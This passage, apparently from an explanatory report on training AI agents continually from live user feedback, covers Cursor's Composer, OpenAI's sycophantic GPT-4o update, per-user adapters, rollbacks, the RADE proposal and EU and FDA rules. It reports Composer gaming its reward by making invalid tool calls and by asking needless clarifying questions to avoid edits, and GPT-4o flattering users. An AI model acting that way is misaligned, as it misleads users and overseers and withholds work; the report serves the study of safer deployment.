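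The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day. This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Rewards from real users are noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make any progress. They expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer's feedback also arrives quickly, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users checking on them every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

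Unlike the four research systems that retrain an agent in use, Cursor tests a new version before release and can stop the release if the version regresses. Jackson and colleagues don't say how large a regression has to be to stop a release, how often a version fails, or whether the tests cover safety.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Training twice taught Composer to avoid a penalty without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking.

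In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid call to one of the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

Discarding examples of broken calls can make those calls more probable. Suppose a success gets a reward of +1, a failure gets −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then averages −0.6, while a discarded broken call in effect gets 0. As training makes failed attempts less probable, other responses become more probable, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, an honest attempt has the higher average reward.

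An idle-time system could create the same loophole if it discarded jobs that crashed or that the user interrupted. MetaClaw excludes all failed attempts from weight training, so that training never penalises failure.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

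An agent that practises overnight with nobody to answer its questions might learn to ask too little, because attempts that stop to ask never finish. Whether training makes an agent ask too much or too little therefore depends on details of the reward that may seem unimportant. A gate that tests only whether the agent asks before overwriting a file would pass an agent that asks about everything, so it should also include requests that the agent ought to carry out without asking.

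Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to finish their work will object, so developers can treat each exploit as a bug report. Programmers, for example, can see when an agent won't edit their code. But users won't object to faults they can't see, like the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiments, or to faults they enjoy.

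### What Cursor's A/B test measured

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users at the same time and comparing the results. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or any margin of error. They also don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, and 10% of conversations originally included a dissatisfied reply, the new rate would be about 9.7%. A company would need about 140,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and Cursor may well have had that many.

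However, the improvements aren't independent evidence that Composer got better, because Cursor trains on users' responses and on what happens to the agent's edits, and two of the three measures in the test are of the same kind. The question-asking exploit could also have improved the results. If an agent avoids risky edits, more of its remaining edits will probably survive, and asking a question is often quicker than writing code. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran the test before or after they fixed the exploit.

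Cursor also chose which measures and faults to publish, and it had already fixed both of the faults it describes. The test compares how people used the two versions. It doesn't compare how often each version deleted files without permission or wrote insecure code, so it can't show whether live training made Composer more or less safe.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

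OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

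Two changes that are each harmless can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before the update) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 20% (after either change alone) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
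| 30% (after both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Each change passes on its own because the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but training favours flattery when both changes are made. Nightly updates can combine in the same way.

Before release, OpenAI ran standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality on the combined model, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

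OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model, and the only warning came from some of them, who said that this one "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model that has learned to get approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. Any operator who trains an agent on its user's reactions has the same problem, so at least one test should use evidence that was not used in the reward.

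OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned a trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would use a model before everyone else. It also promised to announce even subtle changes, which it hadn't done in advance for this one because it had expected the effect to be small.

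These details come from OpenAI's second account. Its first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), an independent software developer and blogger, called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer second one. Even in the second, OpenAI doesn't report how much more often the model flattered people. It also doesn't report any experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so the role it gives the ratings is its own early judgement. That judgement is more believable because it fits what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

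### One shared model or an adapter for each user

A company can test a shared model once for everybody, but if each user has a personal adapter, every adapter is a different model and needs its own test.

| | One shared model | An adapter for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | One set of tests covers everyone | Each adapter needs its own tests |
| Trial on a small group | Possible before full release | Possible for the training method, but not for one person's adapter |
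| Evidence of a fault | Many users meet the same fault | One user may be the only person to see it |
| Reach of a fault | Everyone | One user, unless the method harms many adapters in the same way |
| Rollback | One earlier version for everyone | A separate history for each user |

The difference in testing time is large. A gate of 300 test conversations, run one after another, takes two and a half to five hours. If 10,000 users each get a nightly update, that is 25,000 to 50,000 hours of test conversations every night.

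An operator could instead test a random sample of adapters each night. If 300 adapters all passed a reliable test, the operator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the adapters were faulty. This would be useful evidence about the training method, but up to 100 of the 10,000 users could still have a faulty adapter, and the operator would have no way of knowing which users they were.

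One person also produces too little data to reveal a small change. Someone who has 20 conversations a day with an assistant would need about 39 years to detect the change in dissatisfied replies calculated for Composer. In a month, they could reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise in dissatisfied replies from 10% to 18%. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would produce more data than one person but less than all of Composer's users. A firm with 500 programmers who each had 20 conversations a day could detect the small change in about four weeks.

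A provider of personal adapters could still pool evidence across users about its training method. Each week it could pick half of its users at random, hold back their updates, and compare how often the agents in each group took an action without permission. The users without updates would be a control group for safety, which both companies' accounts lack. But a fault that affects only one person would not show up in the averages, so the provider would also need some tests for each adapter.

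### What a rollback restores

OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours, while restoring the weights took a day. Restoring a personal adapter should be much quicker if the operator has kept the old ones, since Zhai and Wang's system loads one in about a second. At 80 megabytes each, a year of nightly adapters takes up about 29 gigabytes per user. Keeping only the last two weeks of adapters and one per month would reduce this to about 2 gigabytes.

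Deciding which version to restore is harder. OpenAI needed about three days from the start of the release to recognise the fault, and it had only one new version to suspect. At its fastest pace, Cursor would release 14 versions of Composer in that time. An assistant updated nightly would have had three new versions, but if the fault had built up slowly, the last good version might be weeks old. An operator who saves test results with each adapter can look for the date when the behaviour began to change.

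Restoring an agent's earlier weights doesn't change its notes. Suppose an assistant stops asking before it overwrites files, and in the same week writes a note that the user prefers not to be interrupted. After a rollback, the assistant would still read that note and might behave almost as badly. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

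After a rollback, the training buffer may still hold attempts by the faulty version that earned high rewards, and training on them the next night could teach the fault again. The operator should delete those records and also correct the reward if it caused the fault. Version numbers on each record, like the ones MetaClaw uses for its skill library, would make the affected records easy to find. A rollback can't restore a file the agent has overwritten or recall an email it has sent, so it can't replace a test before release.

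### Changing weights less often than notes

Cursor updates its weights as fast as it can, but *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) makes a case for updating weights rarely. It proposes that an assistant first store new information as text that people can correct or delete. A pattern that proves stable may eventually justify a weight update, but these updates should be less frequent and "surrounded by regression tests", which check that what used to work still does. Between text storage and weight updates, the paper calls for rules on what the memory may store, who can retrieve it and when it expires.

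Under this scheme, a new preference for ISO 8601 dates would start as a note. If the user still wanted the format three months later, the operator could train it into the weights. A preference that lasted only one project would never be trained in.

Abbas and colleagues would test each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from the usual work. They measure the drift between two versions as

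$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, declining, or passing the request to a person. Suppose an assistant asks for permission in 300 of 1,000 test requests. After an update it still asks in 300, but it has stopped asking in ten cases and started in ten others. The overall rate is unchanged, yet the drift is 2%, and the operator has 20 requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure also can't detect a worse answer of the same type, so Abbas and colleagues would use it together with tests of correctness.

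The formula assumes that each version always does the same thing with the same request, but real agents choose their words partly at random. If an agent asks for permission 90% of the time, two runs of the same request will differ in whether it asks 18% of the time, even without an update. An operator would therefore need to run each version several times and compare the rates, or switch off the randomness during the test.

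Drift between consecutive versions is also a poor guide to total drift over the long run. If it is 0.5% every night, the total after 30 nights could be anything from zero to 15%, depending on whether the changes cancel out. Comparing the current version with the released model would measure the total directly.

The proposal takes its name from risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, a score for the whole system:

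$$\mathrm{RADE}=U-\lambda C,\qquad\text{subject to } p_k\leq\epsilon_k$$

U is the average value delivered per request, counting a request as zero if the system doesn't complete it correctly. C is the average cost per request, including retries, human review and any failures that can reasonably be priced, and λ converts cost into the same units as value. The probability p of each severe harm must stay below a fixed limit ε, whatever the benefit, so these harms are left out of the score.

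For example, an update might raise the value of an average request from 80 to 85 cents at the same cost. But if it also made the assistant send private information to the wrong person once in 5,000 requests, and the limit was once in 10,000, the operator would have to reject the update.

Strict limits like this are a practical reason to update less often. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 250 to 500 hours of test conversations. An operator could do this much testing every three months, but could hardly do it every night.

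Updating less often doesn't necessarily do less damage to old abilities. The damage depends on how far the weights move in total, so one large update every three months could do as much harm as 90 small ones. Infrequent updates can still largely meet Cursor's preference for on-policy data, because if the weights haven't changed for three months, all the attempts from that period came from the current weights, and only the notes will have varied. The main drawback is that the agent has to rely on its notes for longer, and some failures, such as Kimi-K2.5's trouble with file tasks, improved little with notes alone. Abbas and colleagues make a conceptual argument without experiments, so the best interval between updates is unknown.

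### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that learn after release, but only for high-risk ones, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. The rules usually don't cover an ordinary personal assistant. The main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is for developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

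After any substantial modification, a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already decided on them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Neither rule applies yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the text on EUR-Lex sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

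The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Plans can cover automatic updates and versions adapted to one patient, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, but any departure from the plan requires a new submission. The guidance isn't legally binding.

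Both arrangements let a regulator or assessor approve a procedure for changing a model instead of each new set of weights. The operator of a nightly assistant could adopt such a procedure voluntarily, by fixing the training method, the tests and the conditions for rollback in advance. Listing the changes themselves would be harder, since they depend on what the user does. Most makers of AI devices weren't using such plans between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which suggests that they don't find them easy or attractive either. The FDA (2026) asked for comments in August on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.
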